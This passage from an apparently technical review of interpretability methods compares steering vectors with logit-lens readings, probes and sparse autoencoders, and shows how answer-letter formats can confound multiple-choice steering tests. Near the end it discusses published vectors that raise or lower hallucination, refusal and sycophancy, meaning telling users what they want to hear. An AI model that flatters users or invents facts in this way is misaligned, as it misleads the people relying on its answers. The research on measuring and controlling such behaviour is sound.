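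If $v$ works only through the direct path, it should raise the log-odds of "helmets" over "helmet" by the same amount on every prompt, apart from the effect of the final normalization. If it instead raises "geese" mainly after "goose" and "helmets" mainly after "helmet", it makes the model form the plural of the word in the prompt, which the list of words doesn't show.

Checking only the model's answers can hide this difference. After "goose", the unsteered model may already rank "geese" above all other plurals, so raising every plural's score equally could make "geese" the top answer.

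The outcome of the test falls into one of four cells.

| | Steering works | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Reading succeeds** | The two explanations may be the same. The size of the shift and its pattern across prompts should also match. | The information is there, but the model may not use it, or the vector may be a poor way to change it. |
| **Reading fails** | The vector may work through later layers, or the reading method may be too weak. | Neither explanation has support, though both methods may have missed something. |

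"Reading succeeds" can mean that a vector's own translation includes the words the vector promotes, or that a lens or probe finds the answer in the model's activations, with or without steering. Researchers have used both meanings in experiments on function vectors, and a result about one doesn't necessarily hold for the other.

### Vectors with the same translation and different effects

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, extracted vectors for tasks such as giving the opposite of a word. They first recorded the average output $\bar a$ of each attention head on prompts with ten correct examples. They then ran the model on prompts $\tilde p$ with shuffled answers, set one head's output to its average from the correct prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer $y$ rose:

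$$\mathrm{effect}(a)=P(y\mid\tilde p,\;a:=\bar a)-P(y\mid\tilde p).$$

"Function Vectors in Large Language Models" builds a function vector for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, by summing the average outputs of the ten attention heads with the largest effects across tasks. Adding this vector at layer 9 of 28 to prompts without examples raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. Adding the average residual stream at the same layer instead raised it to only 9.5%. These figures cover only questions that the model could answer when given ten examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector switches on.

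The logit lens translated many of the vectors into sensible words. The vector for plurals gave plural nouns, and the one for capitals gave "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris". The antonym vector gave words related to reversal, such as "negate", but the English-to-French vector gave nonsense.

Todd and colleagues then asked whether the translation captured what made the vectors work. Let $D(v)$ be the logit lens's distribution over tokens for a vector $v$, and let $Q$ be the same distribution limited to its top 100 tokens. They searched for a new vector with this translation by minimizing the cross-entropy

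$$\hat v=\arg\min_v\;\mathrm{CE}\big(Q,\,D(v)\big),$$

and repeated the search with all 50,000 or so tokens. The new vectors matched their targets closely, with KL divergences below 0.02. The table gives the accuracy of each vector on prompts without examples.

| Task | Original vector | Same top 100 tokens | Same full distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalize | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
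| Country to capital | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Present to past | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Singular to plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

For four of the six tasks, a vector with nearly the same top 100 tokens had almost no effect. An output-level explanation that lists the words a function vector promotes therefore does not identify the vector, even if the list is long and accurate.

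The capitals task is a partial exception, since promoting a list of capitals recovered more than half of the accuracy. This may be because the model already ranked the right city above the others. The two rebuilt vectors can't be compared reliably on this task, because their accuracies varied by 15 to 19 percentage points between runs.

The vectors matched to the full distribution recovered most of the accuracy on antonyms and French. This is unsurprising, because the vocabulary has many more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so a perfect match to every token's score would almost determine the vector's direction. The translation contained the information, but spread over thousands of low-ranked tokens that nobody would read. The remaining losses may come from the vector's length, which the normalization discards, or from small errors that affect later layers more than the unembedding.

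The choice of layer provides separate evidence. Function vectors worked best when added in the early and middle layers and lost most of their effect in the late ones. A vector that worked only through the direct path should work about equally well at any layer, so this pattern suggests that function vectors depend on computations in the layers between where they are added and the output.

Todd and colleagues also found that they could sometimes build a vector for a new task by adding and subtracting existing ones. To get "give the capital of the last country in a list", they added the vectors for "copy the last item" and "give the capital of the first country", then subtracted the one for "copy the first item". With the resulting vector, GPT-J reached 60% accuracy, compared with 32% from ten worked examples. But a similar combination for French translation reached only 6%.

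These results may not extend to other models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested function vectors and related methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. Performance varied widely, and many models showed no improvement even after a search over layers and numbers of heads.

### Steering where no lens finds the answer

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) compared steering and reading across 12 tasks and six models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Each function vector was the average activation on 15 prompts, each with five worked examples, minus the average on the same 15 questions without examples. Nadaf expected steering to fail wherever the logit lens couldn't find the correct answer in the model's activations.

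Steering succeeded without a readable answer in 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, while the answer was readable but steering failed in only 3. Steering and reading both succeeded in 58 and both failed in 1. In the most striking example, adding a vector for capitals at layer 4 of the base Llama model gave an accuracy of 88.0%, but the capital was among the logit lens's top ten tokens for at most 5.6% of the questions at any layer.

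Translating the vectors themselves into tokens was also uninformative. Even for vectors with accuracies above 0.90, the top tokens included fragments such as "deo" and "aday", and on average at most 3.5% of the top 50 were correct answers to the task. Todd and colleagues did find readable vectors for plurals and past tense, but they used other models and built their vectors from a few selected heads. Whether a function vector is readable may therefore depend on how researchers extract it.

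The comparison between steering and reading has several weaknesses. Nadaf applied the logit lens to activations from unsteered prompts without examples, on which the base Llama model named the right capital only 8% of the time. The reading of 0.056 came from the last layer, where the logit lens shows the model's own prediction, so the reading mostly reflects that the unsteered model wasn't about to answer correctly.

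A fairer test is to read the activations after steering. Nadaf did this too, and the capital still appeared in the top ten for at most 7.8% of questions at any later layer. But if the steered model was about to name the capital in 88% of cases, the last layer's reading should have been at least that high. The mismatch probably comes from the scoring. The lens was scored on whether the answer's first token came up immediately, whereas steering counted as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in the next five tokens. The model may have written something else first, such as a quotation mark.

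The counts also depend on how one measures success. The 0.880 is the result for the best of eight prompt templates, and the average is 0.665. Nadaf defines successful steering as an average accuracy above 0.10, but the reported counts match the best template for each task. With the averages, steering works without a readable answer in 9 cases, and the answer is readable without successful steering in 8. Three of those 8 come from a task about reversing sentiment, where the reading only had to distinguish positive from negative, so a threshold of 0.10 means little. Excluding them leaves 9 to 5, which is still less one-sided than 10 to 3.

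The threshold also separates cases that hardly differ. A reading of 0.105 for first letters on the base Gemma model counts as a success, and one of 0.091 for synonyms on the instruction-tuned Mistral model counts as a failure. With fewer than 90 questions per task, the two differ by about one question.

Nadaf tried two other ways of reading the activations to check whether the logit lens was too weak. The first, a diagonal version of the tuned lens, made the answer readable in only 1 of 14 cases (this analysis counted 14 gaps, not 10). It could only rescale each entry of the activation and add an offset, whereas Belrose and colleagues' original uses a full matrix. Nadaf considers this restriction conservative, but it makes the lens more likely to miss information, so the failure is weaker evidence that the information is absent.

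The second reader was a small nonlinear probe, trained separately for each task and layer and tested on unseen inputs. It closed 5 of the 10 gaps. For first letters on the instruction-tuned Gemma model, it put the right letter in its top ten 91% of the time, compared with 8% for the logit lens.

The five remaining gaps don't show that the answers are absent. Three involve the colors of objects, where there are only about eight possible answers. A probe that always listed the same common colors would score well on a top-ten measure, and probes trained on shuffled answers scored at least 0.88, so the test could hardly have detected real information about colors. The probe could also miss information that was there. It scored 0.000 for capitals on the base Gemma model, where the logit lens scored 0.933, perhaps because the probe had to learn every city's name from a few dozen training examples.

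Steering sometimes made the answer much easier to read from the activations. For object colors on the instruction-tuned Mistral model, the logit lens's score rose from 0.012 to 0.918. Within each model, tasks with larger increases tended to have higher steering accuracy, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.88. Readings of steered activations can therefore be informative even when the steering vector's own translation is nonsense.

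Other work also suggests that readings are useful on average. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) used the logit lens to predict which concepts researchers could steer. Across five models, the predicted and actual rankings correlated at 0.86 to 0.91, and predictions of the best layer correlated at 0.63 to 0.92. This is compatible with Nadaf's results, since a measure can rank concepts well and still fail for some of them. Researchers can use good readings to decide which vectors to try, but a bad reading alone isn't enough to reject an activation-level explanation.

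### Information that a probe finds and the model doesn't express

In the opposite failure, a probe reads something from the activations that has no visible effect on the output. Before concluding that the model has hidden information, a researcher needs to rule out that the probe computed that information itself.

Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced a test for this. A control task keeps the same inputs but replaces the labels with random ones. If the real task is to label words as nouns or verbs, the control might assign each word a random label and use it every time the word appears. The only way to learn this is to memorize the assignments. The probe's selectivity, as Barez and colleagues write it, is

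$$\mathrm{selectivity}=\mathrm{accuracy}_{\mathrm{real}}-\mathrm{accuracy}_{\mathrm{control}}.$$

Suppose one probe reaches 97% on the real labels and 92% on the random ones, and a simpler probe reaches 95% and 70%. The simpler probe is slightly less accurate but provides much better evidence about the activations. Hewitt and Liang found a similar pattern in part-of-speech tagging, where linear probes were about as accurate as nonlinear ones and more selective.

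Control tasks also have problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random labels don't resemble real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but it always has the same label in the control task, so the best strategy is to memorize each word's label. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe reached 74.5% accuracy on the control task, only about 20 points below its accuracy on real parts of speech. This made it the worst probe in the study by selectivity, although the researchers' other tests indicated the opposite. They concluded that success on random labels may not be due to the probe alone.

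A control is more useful when it is designed around a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a chain of reasoning would produce the right answer when the researchers inserted them into another run. States from early in the chain worked more often, so a probe could do well just by recognizing position. One control therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 main probes did better than this control, so they must have used more than position. Their average advantage was 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

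High selectivity still doesn't show that the model uses the information. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, studied how far the two can differ for factual knowledge. They took about 1,700 questions with a single correct answer, such as who made a particular vehicle, and sampled 1,000 answers to each from three models. For each question $q$, they measured knowledge as the share of pairs of a correct answer $a$ and an incorrect answer $\tilde a$ that a scoring method $S$ puts in the right order:

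$$K=\frac{\text{number of pairs with } S(q,a)>S(q,\tilde a)}{\text{number of pairs}}.$$

An external method uses only the model's token probabilities, while an internal method can also use its activations. The internal method was a linear probe applied to the activation after the question and a proposed answer. The three external methods tested were the probability of writing the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability of replying "True" when asked whether the answer was correct.

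One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gave eight pairs. The correct answer scored higher in three of the pairs by the probability of writing it, in five by the "True" method, and in all eight by the probe.

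The probe beat every external method for all three models and all four kinds of question. Its score was on average 40% higher than the best external method's, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% higher for Gemma. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

The activation-level explanation ("the model represents the right answer") and the output-level one ("the model thinks it's BMW") can both be true because they concern different moments. The probe read activations from after the model had processed "Volvo Buses", and these activations don't exist when the model is about to write "BMW". Similarly, people can recognize a name they couldn't recall. The "True" method also gives the model the proposed answer, and it was the best external method in every setting.

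Gekhman and colleagues' definition requires the probe to beat every possible external method, but they could test only three, so a better question to the model might reveal some of the missing knowledge. The experiment also doesn't show whether the probe's direction affects the model's answers, because the researchers used it to choose among answers, not to steer the model. Choosing the sampled answer the probe scored highest raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. When the correct answer was always among the candidates, accuracy rose to 32.0%.

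### Features that detect and features that steer

A direction's translation and its effect can also both be clear and still not match. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) studied this in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* using sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Each feature has one set of weights that detects it in an activation and another that adds it back.

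They gave each feature an input score and an output score, both based on the feature's top 20 tokens in the logit lens. The input score is the share of the tokens that activate the feature most strongly that are also in this list. For the output score, they strongly amplified the feature after the neutral prompt "In my experience," and found the listed token that the model now ranked highest. With $r$ as that token's rank, $p$ as its probability and $|V|$ as the size of the vocabulary, the score is the increase in

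$$\left(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

compared with the unsteered model.

In two Gemma models, features in the first half of the layers mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero. Features in the last third showed the reverse, and those in between had low scores on both. Few features scored high on both.

One feature with a high input score responded to the word "primary", and the logit lens also translated it as "primary". When the researchers amplified it strongly, the model repeated "school", as if continuing from "primary". A researcher who predicted more uses of "primary" would have been wrong, even though the translation was accurate and the effect made sense. If a feature represents the previous word, the prediction should be what usually follows that word. By contrast, a feature for "hair" with a high output score led the model to write about a girl whose hair was a mess.

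Arad and colleagues found that keeping only features with high output scores roughly doubled the number of relevant words in steered text. This result is partly circular, because they chose features that promote certain tokens and then counted the same tokens. AxBench is a more independent test because another model judges the steered text. The average score on it rose from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another. They report a two- to threefold improvement, but relative to lower scores from an earlier study. The filtered averages also leave out every concept whose feature failed the filter.

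Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, compared lenses, probes and SAEs by using all of them to intervene. They treated each method as a way to turn an activation $x$ into readable features $z$ and back:

$$z=xD,\qquad z\rightarrow z',\qquad x'=z'D^{-1}.$$

For the logit lens, $D$ is the unembedding, and a pseudoinverse replaces $D^{-1}$. To make a model mention yoga, for example, they raised the score of the token "yoga" above all others and converted the result back into an activation. For probes, they added the probe's weights to the activation. They tested ten topics in four models on 210 open-ended prompts, and compared edits of equal relative size, $\|x'-x\|/\|x\|$.

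Every probe identified its topic with 100% accuracy on training and test sentences. But probes, steering vectors and SAEs generally needed much larger edits than the two lenses to make the model mention the topic. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the probes and steering vectors had picked up accidental differences between the example sentences. Another likely reason for the probes' result is that their weights are trained to score activations, not to steer the model.

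The test favored the lenses, because each topic was a word or short phrase and an intervention succeeded if the topic appeared in the text. When the researchers tried to make models write in French, they couldn't use the logit lens, since no small set of tokens stands for a language. Asking the model to discuss a topic produced more coherent text than any of the interventions on activations.

The directions of the edits were a poor guide to whether two methods would have the same effect. SAE edits were almost perpendicular to lens edits for the same topic, even when both made the model write about that topic.

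## Testing whether an output shift reflects meaning or answer format

A steering vector can change a model's answers as a researcher predicted, but for a different reason. Researchers often build and test vectors with multiple-choice questions, which the model answers with a letter. Suppose C stood for "expected" in the questions used to build a vector, and the vector raises the score of C. The vector may make the model judge behavior as more expected, or it may only make the model more likely to write "C". A test in the same format can't distinguish between these explanations.

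*Contrastive activation addition* uses pairs of prompts that, according to *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), differ by only a single token, the answer letter. The resulting steering vector can therefore reflect the letter as well as the behavior. Researchers can randomize which letter goes with the behavior so that the letters cancel out in the average. Tan, Chanin and colleagues did this for 40 datasets in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), but the letters still affected how well steering worked. Steering worked better when the target answer was B in a dataset about accepting correction, and when it was A in one about self-awareness.

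Answer words can cause the same problem. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes models that nearly always wrote "contradiction" when they succeeded on a certain kind of item and "entailment" when they failed. A vector built from the difference between successes and failures would mostly capture a preference for one word over the other.

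### Moving the letters while the vector stays fixed

*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) separates the effects of meaning and answer format by keeping the steering vector fixed and changing only how the answers are written. Its main dataset, NormBank, labels behaviors as taboo, normal or expected in a given situation. For example, cooking food on a boat is taboo for an engineer and expected for a chef. Only the role differs, so the difference in activations should reflect the social norm rather than the topic.

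Each prompt listed "taboo" as A, "normal" as B and "expected" as C, and ended with "Answer:". The researchers averaged the differences in activations at this last token over up to 2,048 pairs to get a vector for each of three contrasts (taboo to normal, taboo to expected, and normal to expected). They did this in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They fixed the layer, about three-quarters of the way through each model, and the strength before testing the vectors on up to 512 new pairs per contrast.

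They then reassigned the letters in the test questions. Let $\Delta s(o)$ be the change in the log-probability of letter $o$ when they add the vector. Call the letters that stood for the target and starting labels during construction $o^+$ and $o^-$, and the letters that stand for them now $n^+$ and $n^-$. The two effects are

$$\text{old-letter effect}=\Delta s(o^+)-\Delta s(o^-),\qquad \text{meaning effect}=\Delta s(n^+)-\Delta s(n^-).$$

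They corrected each effect by subtracting the average effect of five random vectors of the same length. This control can't replace the reassignment, because a vector that only promoted C would also have a larger effect than random vectors.

For example, the vector from taboo to expected can be tested by reassigning the answer letters. A, which used to mean taboo, now means expected, B means taboo, and C, which used to mean expected, now means normal. If the vector works through meaning, A should gain on B. If it works through letters, C should gain on A. Averaged over all models and contrasts, this reassignment gave an old-letter effect of 3.00 in log-odds and a meaning effect of −0.33, compared with 4.63 for both in the original format. The typical odds of the old target letter against the old starting letter therefore rose about 20-fold, while the odds of the intended answer fell by more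 than a quarter.

| Meanings of A, B and C | Old-letter effect | Meaning effect |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

We can also use these figures to estimate roughly how much of the original shift came from letters and how much from meaning. Suppose the vector adds a fixed amount to the score of each letter and each meaning. Each meaning is paired with each letter equally often across the six assignments, so the letter amounts cancel out of the average meaning effect, as do the meaning amounts in the average old-letter effect. The averages are 3.6 for letters and 1.0 for meaning. Their sum, 4.6, is almost exactly the original 4.63, so this simple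 account fits well. By this estimate, a little over three-quarters of the original shift came from letters.

The vectors contain more than a letter. When the models had to answer with the labels themselves, or with invented words such as "dax" for taboo, the same vectors still favored the target answer in all 12 combinations of model and contrast.

### Changing the letters and the rows

In these tests A was always in the first row and C in the last, so the tests could not distinguish a vector that promotes C from one that promotes the last row. Gao and colleagues therefore combined the six assignments of meanings with three sets of symbols (A/B/C, X/Y/Z and 1/2/3) and six row orders, for a total of 108 conditions. They matched symbols by their place in the series, so Z and 3 correspond to C.

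Suppose the vector from taboo to expected meets a question with these rows:

| Row | Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Z | Normal |
| 2 | X | Expected |
| 3 | Y | Taboo |

If the shift follows meaning, X gains on Y. If it follows the place in the series, Z gains on X. If it follows the row, Y gains on Z, because "expected" was in the third row and "taboo" in the first when the researchers built the vector. These are the average effects, this time without subtracting those of random vectors.

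| Model | Meaning | Place in the series | Row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 2.20 | 1.55 | 1.22 |
| Llama | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Mistral | 0.35 | 2.02 | 0.16 |
| Gemma | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.09 |

Row position explained little of the shift except in Qwen, which was also the only model where meaning had the largest effect. The effect of a symbol's place in its series depended heavily on which symbols were used. In Mistral, it was 4.68 with A/B/C, 0.97 with X/Y/Z and 0.32 with digits. Most of the shift was therefore tied to the letters A, B and C, and Gao and colleagues don't regard it as evidence that the models represent an abstract position.

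A model that couldn't understand the new answer key might also seem to follow the old letters. The researchers checked for this with nine questions about each key, such as which symbol means "taboo", and kept the 62 of 72 combinations of model and key that passed. The unsteered models still had average accuracies of only 47 to 51% on the task, where guessing would give 33%. But when the analysis included only pairs that a model answered correctly under all six assignments, the effect of the old place in the series still exceeded the meaning effect by 0.43.

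### The part of the vector that changes the letters

To find out which part of the vector produces the shift, Gao and colleagues calculated the direction in the activations that most increases one letter's logit relative to another's. For letters $a$ and $b$ and the activation $h$ at the "Answer:" token, this direction is the gradient

$$g=\nabla_h\,(z_a-z_b).$$

They calculated gradients for many training prompts and used singular value decomposition to find a few perpendicular directions that account for most of them. Depending on the model, 4 to 16 directions captured at least 90% of the gradients' squared length on other prompts. With these directions as the columns of a matrix $U$, the steering vector splits into two perpendicular parts:

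$$v_\parallel=UU^\top v,\qquad v_\perp=v-v_\parallel.$$

The first part contains 15.4% of the vector's squared length, but by itself it produced 96.3% of the old-letter effect across the five reassignments. The second part contains the other 84.6% and produced 1.0% of the effect.

This contrast partly follows from the method. For a small push, the change in $z_a-z_b$ is approximately $g\cdot v$, so a subspace that contains the gradients accounts for nearly all of any vector's effect on the letters, whatever the vector represents. But the method doesn't guarantee that so much of the steering vector lies in this subspace, since a random vector would typically have less than half a percent of its squared length there.

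A concept isn't needed to produce the effect either. Another vector of the same length, built by averaging the gradients towards the target letter without comparing taboo and expected situations, had nearly twice the original vector's old-letter effect. The difference between the two letters' unembedding rows, which promotes the target letter by the direct path, produced 71% of the original vector's effect.

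These results weaken the activation-level claim that $v$ is the model's direction for expected behavior. They support the narrower claim that part of $v$ promotes the letter C when the model is about to answer. A cosine similarity between $v$ and another vector would mostly compare the other part, which had almost no effect on the answers. Removing the letter component did not leave a clean vector for the concept, since the remainder hardly moved the intended answer even when the researchers rescaled it to the original length. The remainder might still affect open text, because they measured this effect through letters too.

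The layer and token position also matter. With vectors of equal length, the meaning effect was larger than the old-letter effect halfway through the models, but smaller three-quarters of the way through. When the researchers took the activations at the end of the scenario, before the question and options, the old-letter effect fell by 98%. But that vector also hardly changed the intended answer, so using the earlier position was not an easy way to isolate the concept from the answer format.

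Steering vectors often work best when they come from activations just before the answer. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) compared sources of activations for behaviors such as mentioning a given topic or writing in a happy style. Vectors from the last token of the prompt had an average success rate of 48%, compared with about 20% for vectors from answers that already showed the behavior. The most effective position is therefore one where the model may already be preparing an answer in a particular format.

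### Directions that many tasks share

A vector could also change answers by disturbing something the model uses for many kinds of decisions. In *DECODESHARE*, Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded activations while models generated answers to tasks that included arithmetic and commonsense questions, and kept the directions along which activations varied noticeably in every task. In one layer of Llama-2-7B, they studied a shared subspace of 32 directions out of 4,096. Removing it during generation cut accuracy from 44.1% to 28.5%, while comparable removals of other directions generally had little effect.

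Steering vectors for three tasks had 39 to 41% of their length in a shared subspace. Removing the shared part reduced the average shift from 0.038 to 0.031 on yes-or-no questions, hardly changed it on a task about whether one text implies another, and raised it from 0.010 to 0.015 on a sentiment task. The shared part makes up about 15 to 16% of the vectors' squared length. This is close to Gao and colleagues' 15.4%, but probably by coincidence, because the two subspaces are defined differently and removing them had different results.

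The shared directions also do more than set the format. In a late layer, they aligned more closely than other directions did with line breaks and other tokens that lay out an answer. But in the 32-direction subspace from an earlier layer, removing the three directions most closely tied to output tokens didn't reduce accuracy, whereas removing the other 29 did. A vector's overlap with this subspace is therefore a good reason to check whether it also changes answers to unrelated questions, but doesn't show that it affects only the format.

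### When the shift follows meaning

Gao and colleagues found the opposite of their NormBank result on Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of actions that the models had to judge as bad, ok or good. The average meaning effect was positive and larger than the old-letter effect under all five reassignments. The change of task may explain the difference, but they also used earlier layers in three of the four models, a different strength, and pairs that described unrelated actions. Given the results at different depths, the choice of layer could explain part of the reversal.

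The test on MNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, used the same layers and steering strength as the NormBank test. Llama, Mistral and Gemma followed the old letters more than the meaning under all five reassignments, and Qwen did the reverse under all five. Accuracy without steering doesn't fully explain this difference. Qwen's was the highest (up to 83%), but Gemma, which followed the letters most strongly, was also fairly accurate (64 to 67%).

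Researchers can reduce a vector's dependence on letters by averaging vectors from different letter assignments. When Gao and colleagues did this with all six assignments for NormBank, the shift in the original format fell from 4.62 to 1.26, roughly matching the estimate of 1.0 for meaning. The effect on answers written as words rose from 2.8 to 3.9. Across the 108 conditions, the meaning effect was now larger in Llama and Gemma as well as Qwen, but still not in Mistral. An averaged vector therefore needs the same tests as any other, as Tan and colleagues' results also suggest.

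A shift that follows an answer's meaning may still not reflect the intended concept. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, built vectors in Gemma-3-4B from the difference between correct and wrong answers. On questions about social bias and safety, the vectors favored whichever answer the model already gave more probability, even when that answer was wrong. The researchers propose that such vectors strengthen the model's initial answer. To test for this, a researcher can report the shift separately for questions where the unsteered model already gives the target answer more probability and questions where it doesn't.

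### When multiple-choice and open-ended tests disagree

Gao and colleagues also tested published vectors for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) on two Llama-2 chat models. Three language models scored 918 open-ended responses for the behavior on a scale from 0 to 10. On a sample of 180 responses, the models' scores correlated at 0.93 with ratings from people who didn't know which responses were steered.

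| Behavior | Model | Change in multiple-choice log-odds | Change in open-ended score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 13B | +3.81 | +2.72 |
| | 7B | +2.82 | +0.29 |
| Refusal | 13B | +3.76 | +0.10 |
| | 7B | +2.80 | −0.36 |
| Sycophancy | 13B | −0.66 | +0.49 |
| | 7B | −0.29 | +1.74 |

The columns use different scales and steering strengths, so only the directions are comparable. On average, the sycophancy vector looked useless in multiple choice but worked in open text, while the refusal vector showed the reverse pattern. The answer letters don't explain the refusal vector's multiple-choice effect, which stayed nearly the same when the researchers swapped A and B. A vector can therefore pass this swap test without producing the behavior it is named after in open text.

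Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, found a similar mismatch in four models, using a judge that scored open-ended responses from 0 to 4. Sycophancy rose from 1.35 with negative steering to 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with positive steering. Refusal fell from 2.62 to 2.25 with negative steering, but positive steering didn't raise it. Hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 with steering in either direction. Some of this increase may be a scoring error, since *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) warns that judges can mistake nonsense produced by strong steering for hallucination.

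### The minimum set of formats

A random vector is a fairer control if it disturbs the output as much as the steering vector does. *SteerCheck* (2026) therefore adjusts each vector's strength until all of them cause the same KL divergence on neutral prompts. With the vector and its settings fixed in advance, the minimum set is:

1. The original format, to measure the shift that needs explaining.
2. The same letters with their meanings rotated, so that each answer has each letter once. Two options need one swap and three options need two rotations. On NormBank, the original and the two rotations give estimates of 3.6 for letters and 1.1 for meaning, nearly the same as all six assignments.
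3. New symbols in a different row order, with a check that the unsteered model understands the key.
4. Answers written as words, without letters or other symbols.
5. Open-ended responses, scored by judges who don't know which ones were steered.

How many of these formats a vector has to pass depends on the output-level explanation. The first two may be enough if the explanation is only that the vector makes "C" more likely on one test. If the explanation is that the vector makes the model treat behavior as more acceptable, the shift should follow that meaning in all five formats.

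## Checking whether a prompt or a logit bias does the same thing

A steering vector can have the same effect in every answer format even if the model doesn't normally produce the behavior that way. An instruction or a few examples in the prompt might cause the same shift, and so might a logit bias, where a user adds to each token's logit its own fixed amount at every step.

A steering vector and a prompt can shift a model's outputs by the same amount without working the same way internally. To learn more, a researcher can adjust their strengths until the shifts match on one set of inputs, then compare their effects on new inputs, over long generations and inside the model.

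### Comparing outputs at equal strength

The researcher should choose the steering strength that gives the same average change in log-odds as the prompt, and keep it fixed. Otherwise, a later difference between steering and the prompt might only mean that one was stronger.

Averages can also hide disagreement, so the researcher needs the shift on each input. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) compares vectors built from several types of prompt. The vectors raised the average log-odds of the target answer by similar amounts, but 29 to 43% of inputs shifted the opposite way. In a related study, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), the cosine similarities between such vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86.

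Controls that look alike on some inputs can differ on new ones. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tests 36 vectors built from prompts about style, and finds that many traits became much weaker when the model had to summarize a text or write an email. The comparison can also depend on the type of behavior. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering and prompting had similar average scores for personality traits (90.8 and 87.9), but for imitating public figures, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1. A researcher who tested only personality traits could wrongly conclude that the two methods are interchangeable.

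Over a long generation, a prompt stays at the start of a growing text, while an experimenter can keep adding the vector to new tokens, so their effects could become less similar. *VERS* (2026) reports a vector that removed at least 99% of the detected expressions of doubt at every point in an answer, up to the 50th paragraph. *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (2026) compares steering with prompting over 30-turn conversations in which a model played an occupational role. In Qwen, the success rates of the two methods declined at speeds that did not differ significantly (p = 0.071), but with only 18 conversations this is weak evidence that the speeds are equal. In Llama, the success rate declined more slowly with steering, but it started at 11%, compared with 44% for prompting, so it had less room to fall. Matching the strengths of the two methods beforehand would have avoided this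 problem.

### Comparing activations

A prompt changes activations too, and researchers can measure this change in the same units as a steering vector. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, take a response that a model wrote under an instruction and run the model on it twice, with and without the instruction. At each token $i$ of the response, the difference

$$\Delta_i=h_i^{\text{with}}-h_i^{\text{without}}$$

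is the vector that an experimenter would have to add to imitate the instruction. Ordinary steering adds the same $\alpha v$ everywhere, so it can imitate the instruction exactly only if every $\Delta_i$ has the same direction and length. When Heyman and Vandeputte instructed Llama-3.2-3B to be sycophantic, the length varied greatly, with large changes at some tokens and almost none at others.

They then trained a steering method that uses one direction but calculates its strength at each token from the activation there. It outperformed existing steering methods on three benchmarks. A prompt and a vector may therefore share a direction but differ in where they apply it. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) finds that simple maps, such as adding one vector, recover most of a prompt's effect on a model's representations.

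Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, found a larger difference. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one. The state included a bit that depended on the order of the moves. They flipped this bit in the activations without changing the written text. The model then applied the next move to the flipped value in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for similar edits in random directions. When they also changed the next move, the result changed to match, so the edit had given the model a new state to compute from, not just a new answer.

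A function vector for the first version of the task produced the intended next state in 64% of new cases, but it changed the activations in a largely different direction from the edit. The typical cosine similarity between the two changes was only 0.25, and at most 13% of the vector's squared length lay in the 16 directions that the researchers used to edit the bit. The outputs alone might not reveal this difference. This comparison can't rule out that later layers convert the vector into the right edit.

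Shih and colleagues also compared function vectors with the effect of worked examples on two word tasks, past tense in Qwen and Spanish translation in Llama. They took prompts with shuffled answers and replaced the last token's activation with the one from a prompt with correct answers. Replacing it at one layer gave less than 2% of the improvement from replacing it at that layer and all later ones. The function vectors gave 54% and 82% of that improvement at a single layer, but they were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical natural change. When scaled to the natural size, they had little effect. The vectors therefore did not reproduce what correct examples do at that layer in these two cases, which were chosen because steering worked well.

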